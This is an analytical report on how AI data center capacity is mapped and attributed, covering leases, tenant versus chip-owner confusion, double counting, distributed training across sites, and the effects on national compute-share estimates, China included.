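The best figures for rented AI capacity come from companies that do little else. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* gives the size of its fleet at the end of each year, from which the average is easy to work out:

| End of year | Data centers | Active power | Average per data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 70 MW | 7 MW |
| 2024 | 32 | over 360 MW | about 11 MW |
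| 2025 | 43 | over 850 MW | about 20 MW |

CoreWeave had contracted for a total of about 3.1 GW by the end of 2025. The Energy Mag reports that CoreWeave had 1.5 GW active and about 3.7 GW contracted six months later.

The sites on Epoch AI's map average about 160 MW, eight times as much as a typical CoreWeave data center at the end of 2025. This difference helps explain why Epoch AI's spring 2026 table gives locations for only about 5% of CoreWeave's chips.

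The report can also be used to check an estimate of how many chips CoreWeave has. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave had 780,000 H100-equivalents in service at that date, which is about 920 for each of its 850 megawatts of active power. Epoch AI's figures are roughly 690 per megawatt for a site full of H100s and 1,200 for one full of B200s, so a fleet with both should fall between them, assuming that CoreWeave's "active power" means about the same as IT power.

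But the report is little help in finding the buildings. Its properties section says that CoreWeave leases data center space in places including the United States, the United Kingdom, Spain, Sweden and Norway, but gives no data center addresses. The letter to shareholders says that nine of the ten leading AI model providers rent from CoreWeave and that no customer accounts for more than 35% of its contracted future revenue, down from 85% a year earlier, but it names none of these customers. CoreWeave also says it is increasingly building its own sites, so the leased part of its fleet may shrink.

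How much a landlord discloses depends on who owns it. Core Scientific, a former bitcoin-mining company that now rents data centers to CoreWeave, is listed on Nasdaq and reports its capacity every quarter. It was billing customers for 485 MW of colocation at the end of September 2026, up from 395 MW three months earlier, according to Baxtel's *Core Scientific*. QTS, which is owned by the private equity firm Blackstone, says it does not disclose its customers.

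### Leases that have not yet begun

Under US accounting rules, a tenant records a lease on its balance sheet when the landlord makes the space available. Before then, a company that has signed a large lease describes it only in a note to its accounts. These notes have become a good early sign of how much space a company intends to rent.

Microsoft (2025) reported $92.7 billion of leases that had not begun, and Microsoft (2026) reported $329.1 billion a year later. The company added $132.5 billion of that in the last quarter, according to Fierce Network's *Microsoft Azure crosses $100B mark as growth hits four-year high*. Meta's total has grown faster. The data service OpenCapital gives $58.1 billion for the third quarter of 2025, Meta's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026) gives $182.9 billion for the end of March, and BTW Media reports $279.0 billion for the end of June.

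| Tenant | Date | Leases not yet begun | Start dates | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | June 30, 2025 | $92.7 billion | Fiscal years 2026 to 2031 | 1 to 20 years |
| Microsoft | June 30, 2026 | $329.1 billion | Fiscal years 2027 to 2033 | 1 to 20 years |
| Meta | March 31, 2026 | $182.9 billion | 2026 to 2036 | Over 1 to 30 years |
| Meta | June 30, 2026 | $279.0 billion | 2026 to 2036 | Over 1 to 30 years |

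Meta signed about $68 billion more in leases in July. None of these totals is for AI alone. Microsoft describes its leases as "primarily for datacenters", and Meta's include colocation and some network infrastructure.

Oracle's balance sheet for November 30, 2025, listed $16.3 billion in long-term operating lease liabilities. That figure covers only leases that had already begun, so it isn't directly comparable to the other two companies' much larger figures.

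To turn such a commitment into megawatts, an analyst needs the rent and the length of the leases:

power = total commitment / (yearly rent per megawatt × years)

Batson gives an average rent, excluding electricity, of $141 per kilowatt per month for blocks above 20 MW, or about $1.7 million per megawatt per year. At that price, Microsoft's $329.1 billion would pay for about 19 GW for 10 years or 10 GW for 20 years. Most new leases raise the rent by at least 3% a year, which would reduce the 20-year figure to about 7 GW. If some of the contracts cover servers as well as space, the capacity could be much lower. The total is good evidence that Microsoft plans to rent several gigawatts, but it doesn't show how many.

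Microsoft has not disclosed the main facts needed to map these leases. BTW Media notes that the company has not given the locations, the landlords, the power, the amounts starting each year, or the share that depends on conditions in the contracts. Microsoft was not using any of this capacity at the date of the accounts, so these leases can't account for chips already running but missing from maps.

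Accounting rules can also make spending appear to fall when nothing physical has changed. Microsoft's capital expenditure includes finance leases, which resemble purchases, for example because they cover most of a building's useful life. It excludes operating leases, which are closer to ordinary rent. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* reports that Microsoft extended the estimated life of its data centers from 15 years to 25 at the start of its 2027 fiscal year. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year one, so more of Microsoft's future leases will count as operating leases.

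Microsoft's forecast of capital expenditure for 2026 fell from $190 billion to about $175 billion as a result, although its plans were largely unchanged, according to CFO Dive. Epoch AI checks estimates of chip ownership against each company's spending, so an analyst who mistook the drop for a real cut could conclude that Microsoft was adding fewer chips.

### Missing owners and users in Epoch AI's records

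Epoch AI keeps one record per site, plus separate chip records. Each chip record gives the number of chips of one type at one site on a given date. Epoch AI also publishes how many records have each field filled in.

| Field | Records filled in | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chip owner of a site | 86 of 96 | 90% |
| Users of a site | 71 of 96 | 74% |
| Owner in a chip record | 218 of 248 | 88% |
| User in a chip record | 161 of 248 | 65% |
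| Street address | 82 of 96 | 85% |

So 10 sites have no named owner and 25 have no named user, even with speculative names counted as filled in.

The percentages are shares of chip records. A site with several generations of chips has several records, and a record of a few thousand chips counts as much as one of 100,000. The 65% therefore doesn't mean that Epoch AI knows who uses 65% of the mapped computing power.

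Three of the 10 sites without a named owner are next to each other at Sandston, near Richmond, Virginia. QTS is the landlord, and its work there included refitting two older buildings. Epoch AI's *QTS Richmond 3* (2026) covers the newest of the three. Together they make up a large block of unattributed computing:

| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | Part not yet confirmed by an image |
|---|---|---|---|
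| QTS Richmond 1 | 238 MW | 243,000 | none |
| QTS Richmond 2 | 180 MW | 183,000 | 36 MW, 44,000 H100-equivalents |
| QTS Richmond 3 | 144 MW | 175,000 | 96 MW, 117,000 H100-equivalents |
| Total | 562 MW | 601,000 | 132 MW, 161,000 H100-equivalents |

The last column covers three buildings that were nearly finished in the latest image, from February 2026. Epoch AI assumes they started operating by May. It expects two more buildings at Richmond 3 by early 2027, which would bring the total to 658 MW and 717,000 H100-equivalents.

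Epoch AI's main listed sources for Richmond 2 and 3 are factsheets and environmental permits for power generation, which rarely show whose chips are inside the data centers.

The 562 MW is just under 4% of the IT power on Epoch AI's map, so the missing name has little effect on world totals, but it could greatly change one company's figures. Richmond 1 and 2 held 382,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, most of which the spring 2026 table seems to leave out. If everything at Richmond 1 and 2 belonged to CoreWeave, its located share would rise from 5% to 54%. If it all belonged to Meta, Meta's share would rise from 15% to 38%.

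There is no particular evidence that either company is the owner. But QTS describes a Richmond campus for a single tenant's AI workloads, so identifying that tenant could show who owns most of this computing.

### Four sites with different tenancy arrangements

The evidence for a tenant ranges from the landlord's own statements to a guess, as four sites on Epoch AI's map show:

| Site | Landlord | Tenant | Chip owner | User |
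|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Atlanta | QTS | Microsoft | Microsoft | OpenAI and Microsoft (both likely) |
| QTS Eagle Mountain, Utah | QTS | Unconfirmed | Meta (speculative) | Meta (speculative) |
| Denton, Texas | Core Scientific | CoreWeave | CoreWeave | OpenAI (likely) |
| Colossus 1, Memphis | None, as SpaceXAI owns the site | None | SpaceXAI | Anthropic, since about June 2026 |

Microsoft announced its Fairwater Atlanta data center as one of a network of linked sites, but told a reporter only that it was in Fayetteville. QTS, which has a data center campus there, would not name its customers, and the county's development authority declined to comment. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Microsoft’s newest AI ‘superfactory’ opens at sprawling Fayetteville campus* describes how the newspaper found the location by requesting the city's occupancy certificates, which allow a new building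 to open. In five years, the city had issued certificates for only one data center building, on the QTS campus. It signed the last of them on September 25, and Microsoft said its facility began operating in October.

The method worked because the city had so few data centers. In Northern Virginia, the same request would probably produce a long list of possible buildings. The method also doesn't identify who rents the rest of the campus. By May 2026, two more building shells were going up, and Epoch AI didn't know whether Microsoft was the tenant.

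Epoch AI's *QTS Eagle Mountain* (2026) names Meta as the "speculative" owner and user of the chips planned for this site. Its main sources are QTS's website and a state approval for emergency generators. Such documents don't normally name tenants, so the label is appropriate.

The label is easily lost when someone copies the data into a spreadsheet. Losing it would not yet affect an estimate of running chips, because the latest image, from May 2026, shows the first buildings still without chillers. But Epoch AI expects the site to hold 347,000 H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2027. That is more than the 260,000 listed for Meta across all its mapped sites in the spring 2026 table, so a wrong guess could more than double the company's mapped total.

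Core Scientific opened a bitcoin mine in Denton, Texas, in 2022 and later converted the buildings into data halls for CoreWeave. The landlord is the main source on its tenant here, because its investors want to know how much rent it collects. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Denton TX* (2026) draws partly on Core Scientific's earnings calls to track the site's billable AI capacity from 8 MW in May 2025 to 67 MW at the end of that year and 131 MW by March 2026. By July, Epoch AI's estimate was 262 MW, close to the 260 MW that CoreWeave had contracted for.

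The 67 MW was about 8% of CoreWeave's active power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Denton had 65,000 H100-equivalents, which is also about 8% of its estimate of CoreWeave's computing capacity in service.

A filing with the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation describes a $110 million fit-out of one existing building as a data hall, from September 2026 to May 2027. The evidence is weakest for the user's identity. Epoch AI lists OpenAI as the likely user, citing a Wall Street Journal report about plans to rent to OpenAI.

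**Colossus 1.** *Anthropic moves into Musk's Memphis data center* (Wittenberg, 2026) reported that Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to rent all the computing capacity at this site, which Elon Musk's company owned. Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic had started using it by June 1. An image from two weeks later showed solar panels beside the building and no major changes since February. The companies' announcement was the only evidence that the user of about 276,000 H100-equivalents had changed.

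Data Center Map's *xAI Colossus 1* calls this deal a lease and Anthropic a tenant. Anthropic is a user as this report defines the term, because it rents chips that SpaceXAI still owns. The word "tenant" could mislead a researcher who assumes that the tenant also owns the chips, as is reasonable at Denton.

A change of user can also distort historical data. In a history of the world's largest AI data centers, Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 in September 2024 and February 2025. Anyone who used that table to trace Anthropic's growth would credit the company with 200,000 H100-equivalents about 15 months before it signed the deal. The separate chip records are meant to avoid this error by giving the user on each date, but more than a third of them have no user listed.

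### When the tenant is not the chip owner

The confirmed tenant of a data center may not own the chips in it. Oracle says that in some of its large AI contracts, "the customer buys the GPUs and supplies them to Oracle". Oracle then runs chips that belong to the customer. In other contracts, the customer pays in advance and Oracle buys the chips.

Oracle says the hardware under both arrangements now totals $75 billion. It gives only a single total, so outsiders can't tell how much of the equipment belongs to customers. Listing Oracle as the owner of every AI chip it operates would overstate its holdings.

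Tenants can also change before a building exists. Glenn Lockwood, a researcher whose list of large AI sites excludes rumors, reports that Microsoft arranged to lease six undeveloped buildings at Abilene, Texas, with 700 MW of capacity, after OpenAI and Oracle backed out. The campus is best known as part of OpenAI's Stargate project, so people could mistakenly attribute all of it to OpenAI.

### Counting one site twice

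A directory that lists both landlords and tenants may have two entries for one building. Baxtel, for example, lists "Core Scientific: Denton, TX" and "CoreWeave: Denton (Core Scientific)" 0.02 miles apart. Its list of nearby sites has similar pairs, such as the entries for a Digital Realty building in Lewisville and for Wells Fargo, the bank that occupies it. A careful reader can tell from the names that the entries are related, but a program adding up megawatts could easily count the same capacity twice.

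The power figures don't make duplicates easy to spot. Data Center Map's *Core Scientific Denton* lists the site under the landlord alone and still describes it partly as a mining operation. These are the figures for Denton:

| Source | Name on the listing | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | CoreWeave | 262 MW of IT power in operation |
| Data Center Map | Core Scientific | 125 MW energized, 298 MW available |
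| Lockwood | CoreWeave and Core Scientific | At least 70 MW leased, 394 MW planned for the whole site |

The figures differ partly because they are from different dates, and CoreWeave has rented much more space since the 70 MW lease. They also measure different things, such as the power connected to the site or the power planned for it. Someone who combined the first two rows without checking the location could mistake them for two sites with a total of 387 MW running.

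Comparing addresses catches many duplicates but not all. Epoch AI has no street address for 14 of its 96 sites, and sources can give different addresses for the same site. Data Center Map places Colossus 1 at 3231 Riverport Road, and Lockwood places it at 3231 Paul R. Lowry Road. Coordinates are more reliable, but two entries at the same point may be separate tenants in a shared building, and deleting one would then omit real computing capacity.

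Adding up capacity from company filings can also count the same megawatts more than once, even when the filings give no addresses. In an invented example, the landlord Harbor reports 25 MW at Harbor Halls, its tenant Northlight reports 8 MW of AI servers there, and the developer Quill reports the same 8 MW as rented computing. These figures add up to 41 MW, but the building has only 25 MW, of which the AI chips use 8 MW. At Denton, the same 260 MW can appear in Core Scientific's colocation business, CoreWeave's active power and, if Epoch AI is right about the user, OpenAI's reported capacity.

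Epoch AI avoids double counting at Denton by keeping one record, under the chip owner's name. It defines a data center as buildings that share a "hardware owner or facility operator", which leaves some choice about where a site ends. At Fayetteville, grouping by operator would put every QTS building in one site, while grouping by hardware owner would separate Microsoft's buildings from those of any other tenant. Both groupings give the same total as long as each building belongs to only one record. Similarly, a total based on company filings should use figures from landlords, chip owners or users, but never a mixture of them.

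## Evidence on computing split across many sites

Recording each site once prevents double counting, but one developer's computing often runs at several sites. A company can spread a single cluster of chips over many buildings in the same district, or connect campuses hundreds of kilometers apart for one training run. It can also answer users' requests with copies of a finished model at separate sites, and these copies don't need a close link with each other.

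Each arrangement causes a different problem for a map of sites:

| Arrangement | How it appears on the map | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| One cluster in many nearby buildings | One record or several, depending on distance and ownership | Some buildings missing or credited to a landlord |
| Distant campuses joined for training | A separate record for each campus | Correct total, but no entry for the combined cluster |
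| Separate sites answering requests | Many records, some of them for small sites | Small sites missing |

### When nearby buildings count as one site

Epoch AI usually groups buildings into one record if they are less than 10 km apart and share an owner or operator, but it sets no hard limit on distance. The buildings "may or may not be networked together", so a shared record isn't evidence that all their chips can work on the same job.

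The rule leaves room for judgment. Suppose Northlight, the invented GPU cloud company, had chips in three buildings along one road, each 8 km from the next. Neighboring buildings would be within the limit, but the two at the ends, 16 km apart, would not. An analyst could reasonably count the buildings as one site or two.

QTS's three neighboring campuses near Richmond, Virginia, for example, have separate records. Counted as one 562 MW site, they would be the fifth largest on the 96-site version of the list. Combining them would also change the number of sites and the average site size.

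### Prometheus

Meta's Prometheus in New Albany, Ohio, is the best-documented cluster spread over a district. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* covers 27 buildings, some of them unfinished, along the full length of a business park. Eighteen are Meta's tents, and four belong to data center landlords (one to QTS and three to Vantage).

While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus, Epoch AI found Amazon and Microsoft data centers in the same business park, so distance alone couldn't define the site. The requirement that buildings share an owner or operator keeps those data centers out of Meta's record, but researchers need to know who uses each building to apply it. A researcher who didn't know that Meta was QTS's tenant could list the QTS building as a separate site.

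| Date | Buildings operating | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 14, 2025 | 1 and 4 | 76 MW | 87,000 |
| January 18, 2026 | 1 to 6 | 368 MW | 419,000 |
| August 31, 2026 | 1 to 10 | 471 MW | 536,000 |
| November 30, 2026 (projected) | 1 to 12 and 16 to 21 | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| July 2028 (projected) | All 27 | 1,022 MW | 1,164,000 |

(Epoch AI has slightly revised the first two capacity figures since its spring 2026 table.)

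Direct evidence for August comes from an infrared drone video, which showed bright roof vents on four of the six tents (67%) beside a gas power plant. The video also suggested that turbines with 138.8 MW of capacity were running, about 69% of the plant's 200 MW. The two shares are close, and they can be compared because a single company uses all six tents.

The November figure is weaker because it rests mainly on construction schedules. Drone images from September offer some support, showing a full set of turbines at a second power plant, but none were running. A later version of the index from Epoch AI lists Prometheus at exactly the projected 676 MW and 770,000 H100-equivalents, which suggests that the forecast was entered as the current figure when its date arrived. If so, no observation had yet confirmed 205 MW of the "current" total, about a third of the growth between the 96-site and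 99-site versions of the index.

Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) explains how the company joins the buildings into one cluster. An extra layer of network switches connects the separate networks inside them, and it can also connect two regions at 16 to 48 petabits (million gigabits) per second. The chips in one part of the network can typically send about 4.5 times as much data in total as their connection to this layer can carry, so they communicate faster with nearby chips than with those in another building.

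Meta writes that Prometheus will connect "tens of thousands of GPUs", but Epoch AI's estimate of 536,000 H100-equivalents implies more than 200,000 Blackwell chips. Meta may have used the phrase loosely, or the network may join only some of the chips at the site.

Meta's clusters can also extend well beyond 10 km. According to Meta's *10X Backbone* (2025), the company's needs have outgrown one campus and the land next to it, so it looks for more sites within a limited distance. It uses simple optical equipment for links of up to 3 km or 10 km, and more complex equipment for longer ones. Links longer than 150 km need amplifier stations along the route, but Meta's first links don't. Two campuses 100 km apart could therefore work as one cluster and still have separate records.

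Such links take a lot of physical work to build. One pair of fibers carries 51.2 terabits per second, so a connection of 16 to 48 petabits per second needs roughly 310 to 940 pairs. Meta says most of these links require new fiber in the ground.

### The link between Microsoft's Fairwater sites

Microsoft has linked two campuses that are much farther apart, its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and near Atlanta. They are roughly 700 miles (1,130 km) from each other, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a dedicated fiber network, the AI WAN, that lets sites in different states train one model together. The company spread the work out because of the availability of land and power. Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, says training now takes more infrastructure than one or two data centers can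 hold.

Microsoft has not published the speed of the link between Wisconsin and Atlanta. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) gives a speed of 800 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), but only for the connection between GPUs inside one site. Both announcements mention 120,000 miles of fiber, but that total does not show the link's capacity. One describes all the fiber as new, while the other says that Microsoft built some of the network's cables and repurposed others it had bought years earlier.

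The announcements are good evidence that the link exists, but weaker evidence that one training run has used most of the chips at both ends, because neither names a model trained that way. Both also describe other uses for the sites, such as answering customers' requests.

Epoch AI's map lists the Atlanta campus, which Microsoft leases from QTS, as a separate 636 MW site. The only sign in the record of its connection to other sites is the project name, "Microsoft AI WAN". Anyone ranking sites by size to find the largest possible training cluster would therefore miss the combination of these sites.

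### Google's training across campuses

Google began earlier but has given less detail about locations. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that Google trained its first Gemini model across several data centers, but their number and the distances between them are unclear. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* says Google split training for Gemini 2.5 among nearby data center buildings. If those buildings were close enough, one map record could cover them all.

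Google's sites in Iowa and Nebraska would be harder to group. SemiAnalysis' *Multi-Datacenter Training* identified three sites about 15 miles (24 km) apart around Council Bluffs and Omaha, and another about 50 miles (80 km) away. Epoch AI's rule would normally separate them because they are all more than 10 km apart. SemiAnalysis says Google was upgrading the sites with high-bandwidth fiber. This would make joint training possible, but it doesn't show that Google trained models across the sites.

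### How fast the links have to be

When several sites train one model, each usually holds a complete copy and processes part of every batch of data. The sites then combine their changes to the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so that all the copies stay the same. For a model with 500 billion parameters, at 4 bytes each, these updates come to 2 terabytes (TB), or 16 terabits. One exchange takes:

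16 terabits / 10 Tbit/s = 1.6 seconds

16 terabits / 100 Gbit/s = 160 seconds

If a batch takes 5 seconds to process and the chips wait during each exchange, they would be idle 24% of the time with the faster link and 97% with the slower one. Distance matters much less. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel each kilometer of fiber, so even 1,130 km adds only about 6 milliseconds each way.

Sites can also exchange updates less often. A method called DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", lets each site process many batches by itself before combining the results:

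combined change = average across sites of (parameters at the last exchange − parameters now)

An optimizer then uses this average to update the shared model. With 500 batches between exchanges over the 100 Gbit/s link, the chips in the example would compute for 2,500 seconds and wait for 160, so they would be idle only 6% of the time.

The copies drift apart between exchanges, which can make the model worse. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that DiLoCo's inventors found only a small loss in performance with up to 500 batches between exchanges. In later experiments, going from one group of chips to eight had the same effect as dividing the computing power used for training by 1.5.

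Google has since tested a version that also avoids most of the waiting. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) divide the model into 24 parts and send one part after each batch while the chips keep working. A central program combines the updates that arrive in time, so a slow or broken group doesn't hold up the others. Models with up to 9 billion parameters performed about as well as ones trained the ordinary way.

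Google has also used the method between real sites. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. The announcement doesn't name the regions or say that Google trained any Gemini model this way. A 500-billion-parameter model would need about 40 times the bandwidth, or roughly 80 to 200 Gbit/s, if the time between exchanges stayed the same.

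The announcement's comparison with ordinary training under frequent hardware failures is less balanced. In a simulation, the new method kept chips doing useful work 88% of the time, against 27% for ordinary training. The paper's results for 1.2 million simulated chips suggest that the 27% is for a system that can't continue without its failed chips. A system that can continue without them reaches 58%.

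Decoupled training also makes it easier to change which sites are training a model during a run. Douillard and colleagues simulated a daily cycle in which extra groups of chips joined when they had spare capacity. When the extra capacity was three times that of the original system and was available for half of the computing work, training took 62% as long. Even a complete map of sites wouldn't show which of them were working together on a given day of such a run.

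### A design with 23 sites

Epoch AI tested the idea at a much larger scale in a 2025 design study. The design would place 10 GW of data centers beside 23 existing gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and connect them with 4,800 km of fiber. To make the test demanding, Epoch AI assumed that the sites exchange updates after every batch.

The required link speed follows from the size of the model and the length of the run:

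1. The model has 72 trillion parameters and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens, which are pieces of text such as words or parts of words.
2. Each batch contains 1.1 billion tokens, so training takes about 1.8 million batches.
3. To finish in 100 days, the sites have about 4.8 seconds for each batch.
4. An exchange should take no more than 5% of that time, or about 250 milliseconds.
5. Signals need 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network. With links of 6 Pbit/s, the whole exchange takes about 220 milliseconds.

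The network would cost about $410 million, with $290 million for fiber and $120 million for switches. That is less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. The true cost could be higher, because the links average about 209 km and many would need the amplifier stations that Meta describes. But even at ten times the price, the network would cost less than 5% as much as building the data centers.

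These links are fast even by the standards of long-distance cables:

| Link | Speed | Time to send 2 TB |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, between two regions | 16–48 Pbit/s | 0.3–1 millisecond |
| Epoch AI's 23-site design | 6 Pbit/s | 2.7 milliseconds |
| MAREA, a transatlantic cable | 200 Tbit/s | 80 milliseconds |
| Google's test across four regions | 2–5 Gbit/s | 53 minutes to 2.2 hours |
| Microsoft, Wisconsin to Atlanta | Not disclosed | Unknown |

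A map like Epoch AI's would probably include all 23 sites, since even the smallest would be nearly twice the average size of the sites it now lists. It would show them as 23 separate records of up to 800 MW each, not as one 10 GW cluster. The world total would still include their computing.

Epoch AI expected companies to build single campuses of several gigawatts before turning to distant ones. Two sites on its map, New Carlisle and Colossus 2, have since passed 1 GW, which fits that prediction. But Microsoft linked its Atlanta campus to a distant site when Atlanta had only about 321 MW in operation, which is evidence against it. The strength of that evidence depends on how often Microsoft uses the linked sites for the same training run.

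### Training over the internet

Low-communication methods also allow separate organizations to train a model together over ordinary internet connections. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes what it calls the largest run of this kind, which trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. At most 20 participants contributed to each update, and the organizers expected each participant to have at least eight Nvidia B200s.

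The participants computed for 20 minutes at a time and then exchanged updates for an average of 70 seconds, so their chips were working about 94.5% of the time. They sent only the largest 1 in 64 changes, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. That averages 0.22 bits per parameter instead of 32, a roughly 146-fold reduction.

The reported connection speeds don't quite fit these numbers. A compressed update for 72 billion parameters is about 2 gigabytes. Uploading it at the stated limit of 110 megabits per second would take 143 seconds, about twice as long as the whole exchange. The limit may apply to each GPU rather than to each participant.

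The run was tiny by the standards of the leading developers. A common estimate of training computation is 6 × parameters × tokens:

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion = about 4.8 × 10²³ operations

Epoch AI's estimates imply that training Grok 4, a leading model from 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 1,000 times as many as Covenant-72B. The gap to the newest models is probably larger. On several standard tests, Covenant-72B scored about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023.

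Another run used mostly consumer GPUs. *Agora* (2026), from the company Pluralis Research, describes how 330 computers, which joined and left during the 40-day run, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. By the same formula, that took about 2.6 × 10²² operations, or roughly 1/19,000 of Grok 4's total. The system was 63% as efficient as a central cluster of H100s.

Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the computation used in the largest training runs conducted over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for leading models. If both trends continued, internet-based training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen this decade, mainly because such projects would struggle to gather enough chips.

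Governance researchers nevertheless expect small linked sites to be harder to observe than a single large data center. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) discusses this concern. Published distributed runs currently account for almost none of the computing missing from Epoch AI's map. Covenant-72B's roughly 160 B200s would need only about a third of a megawatt, while the map's gap is about 18 GW.

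### Sites that answer users' requests

A finished model is much easier to spread across sites. Each copy fits on a small group of chips and can answer requests without exchanging data with the others. Microsoft says a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs at Fairwater has more than 14 TB of shared memory, so a 2 TB model would fit in one. Sending the model to a new site over a 100 Gbit/s link would take 160 seconds, but the site might not need another version for weeks.

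A developer can therefore use whatever space is available. If Quill, the invented AI developer, rented 8 MW in each of ten buildings like Harbor Halls, it would have 80 MW for serving customers. A researcher who missed several of these buildings would underestimate the world total, whereas missing a link between two mapped campuses would not change it.

Serving and training are also becoming harder to tell apart. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many trial answers, and training then favors the ones that score best. The chips producing the answers can use a version of the model that is a few updates old, so they don't need a fast link to the chips doing the training. Epoch AI describes a run called INTELLECT-2 that used more than 800 separate computers this way. Producing the answers took four times as much computing as the training.

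Meta's fleet gives some idea of how much AI computing may be spread over ordinary sites. In an August 2025 presentation, *AI Infra at Meta*, Bland (2025) put the company's Nvidia chips at more than 600,000 H100-equivalents and described infrastructure in dozens of data centers around the world. Epoch AI's record shows no part of Prometheus operating until the following month, and the spring 2026 table shows only about 170,000 H100-equivalents at Meta's other mapped sites. If most of the chips Bland counted were installed, more than 400,000 H100-equivalents were probably at sites missing from that table. Some of those chips may have been used to train models or select posts and advertisements, so the difference doesn't measure how much computing was used to answer requests to AI models.

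## Effects on estimates used in AI governance

Researchers and officials use maps of AI data centers to compare countries, judge how much computing a developer has, and estimate how many sites a rule would cover. For example, a Federal Reserve (2026) analysis compares countries using Epoch AI's data on computing clusters. It says the Chinese figures should be treated as lower bounds, and it leaves China out of its chart of planned clusters because information on Chinese projects is limited.

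The gaps in a map affect each kind of estimate differently:

| Estimate | Error that matters most | Usual direction |
|---|---|---|
| A country's share of AI computing | Omission, at different rates in different countries | Too high for well-mapped countries, too low for others |
| A developer's computing | Misattribution | Too low if sites lack a named user, too high if the developer gets credit for a whole shared site |
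| The number of sites a rule covers | Omission of small sites | Too low |

### National shares of AI computing

Suppose country A has 8 units of AI computing and country B has 2, so A's true share is 80%. Researchers have mapped 60% of A's computing but only 20% of B's, which puts 4.8 units on the map for A and 0.4 for B:

A's apparent share = 4.8 / (4.8 + 0.4) = 92%

If a map covers 60% of A and 20% of B, B's apparent share shrinks from its true 20% to 8%, and A's grows from 80% to 92%. Only the ratio between the two coverage rates matters, so mapping 90% of A and 30% of B would give the same shares. A more complete map can even make the comparison worse. If A's coverage rose to 90% and B's stayed at 20%, total coverage would rise from 52% to 76%, but A's apparent share would rise to 95%.

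Dividing each country's mapped computing by its own coverage would correct this, but nobody knows the coverage. For poorly mapped countries, the result is also very sensitive to errors in the coverage estimate. If B's true coverage were 10% instead of 20%, B would have 4 units and a third of the total.

Epoch AI's 46% figure for its map is worldwide, and most of the mapped sites are in the United States. In spring 2026, the map greatly underrepresented China. Epoch AI's table listed one Chinese site, with 130,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.5% of the map's 5.2 million. An estimate based on trade data puts China's share of the world's computing at about 10%. If that is right, the map included roughly 6% of the computing in China and 28% of the computing everywhere else.

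Epoch AI has since analyzed a Huawei site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. The site has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, or around 80,000 H100-equivalents, so finding a few more like it wouldn't close the gap.

### What chip imports add

The trade-based estimate comes from a database that Epoch AI opened in October 2026. It combines customs records with data on domestic chip production, so a chip counts toward a country even if nobody has found the building it went to. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI computing since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including domestically made chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* notes that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing in China, at least by rated performance, so leaving out domestic chips would greatly understate China's share.

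Customs records also contain errors. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the mismatch consistent with smuggling. An estimate based on the Malaysian records would count about $3.2 billion of servers in Malaysia that are actually in China. Epoch AI's median estimate of all smuggling into China through 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third of the country's total.

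Estimates of China's share also depend on the unit. Using Epoch AI's ownership data, Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents to China, or 5.5%. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gets about 11% from the same database because it measures in gigawatts. The two may have used different versions of the data, but both figures could be right if chips in China do about half as much computing per watt as chips elsewhere.

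Chinese companies also rent computing abroad, which import and ownership data don't capture. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the country's total, including remote access, at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Counting chips and working backward from the needs of Chinese AI models gave nearly the same number. ChinaTalk is confident only that the figure is right to within an order of magnitude, and lists remote access and smuggling as the biggest unknowns.

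According to iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026), the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that remote access to foreign data centers would supply about 24% of China's computing by the end of 2026 and 31% by the end of 2027. It placed three-quarters of those data centers in Southeast Asia. The institute says this computing is hard to measure because cloud providers and data center developers rarely disclose their customers. At 24% of ChinaTalk's total, remote access would supply about 670,000 H100-equivalents.

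| What counts as China's | Share of world AI computing |
|---|---|
| Mapped sites in China, spring 2026 | 2.5% |
| Chips in Epoch AI's ownership data, by performance | 5.5% |
| Chips that have ended up in China since 2022 | about 10% |
| Chips in the ownership data, by power | about 11% |
| Chips that Chinese companies use anywhere | perhaps 14% |

The last row, the roughest of the five, compares ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million with 20.2 million worldwide. Smuggling may explain part of the gap between ownership and location. If the ownership figure of 5.5% leaves out smuggled chips, adding Epoch AI's median estimate of them would raise it to about 9%.

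### Location and legal control

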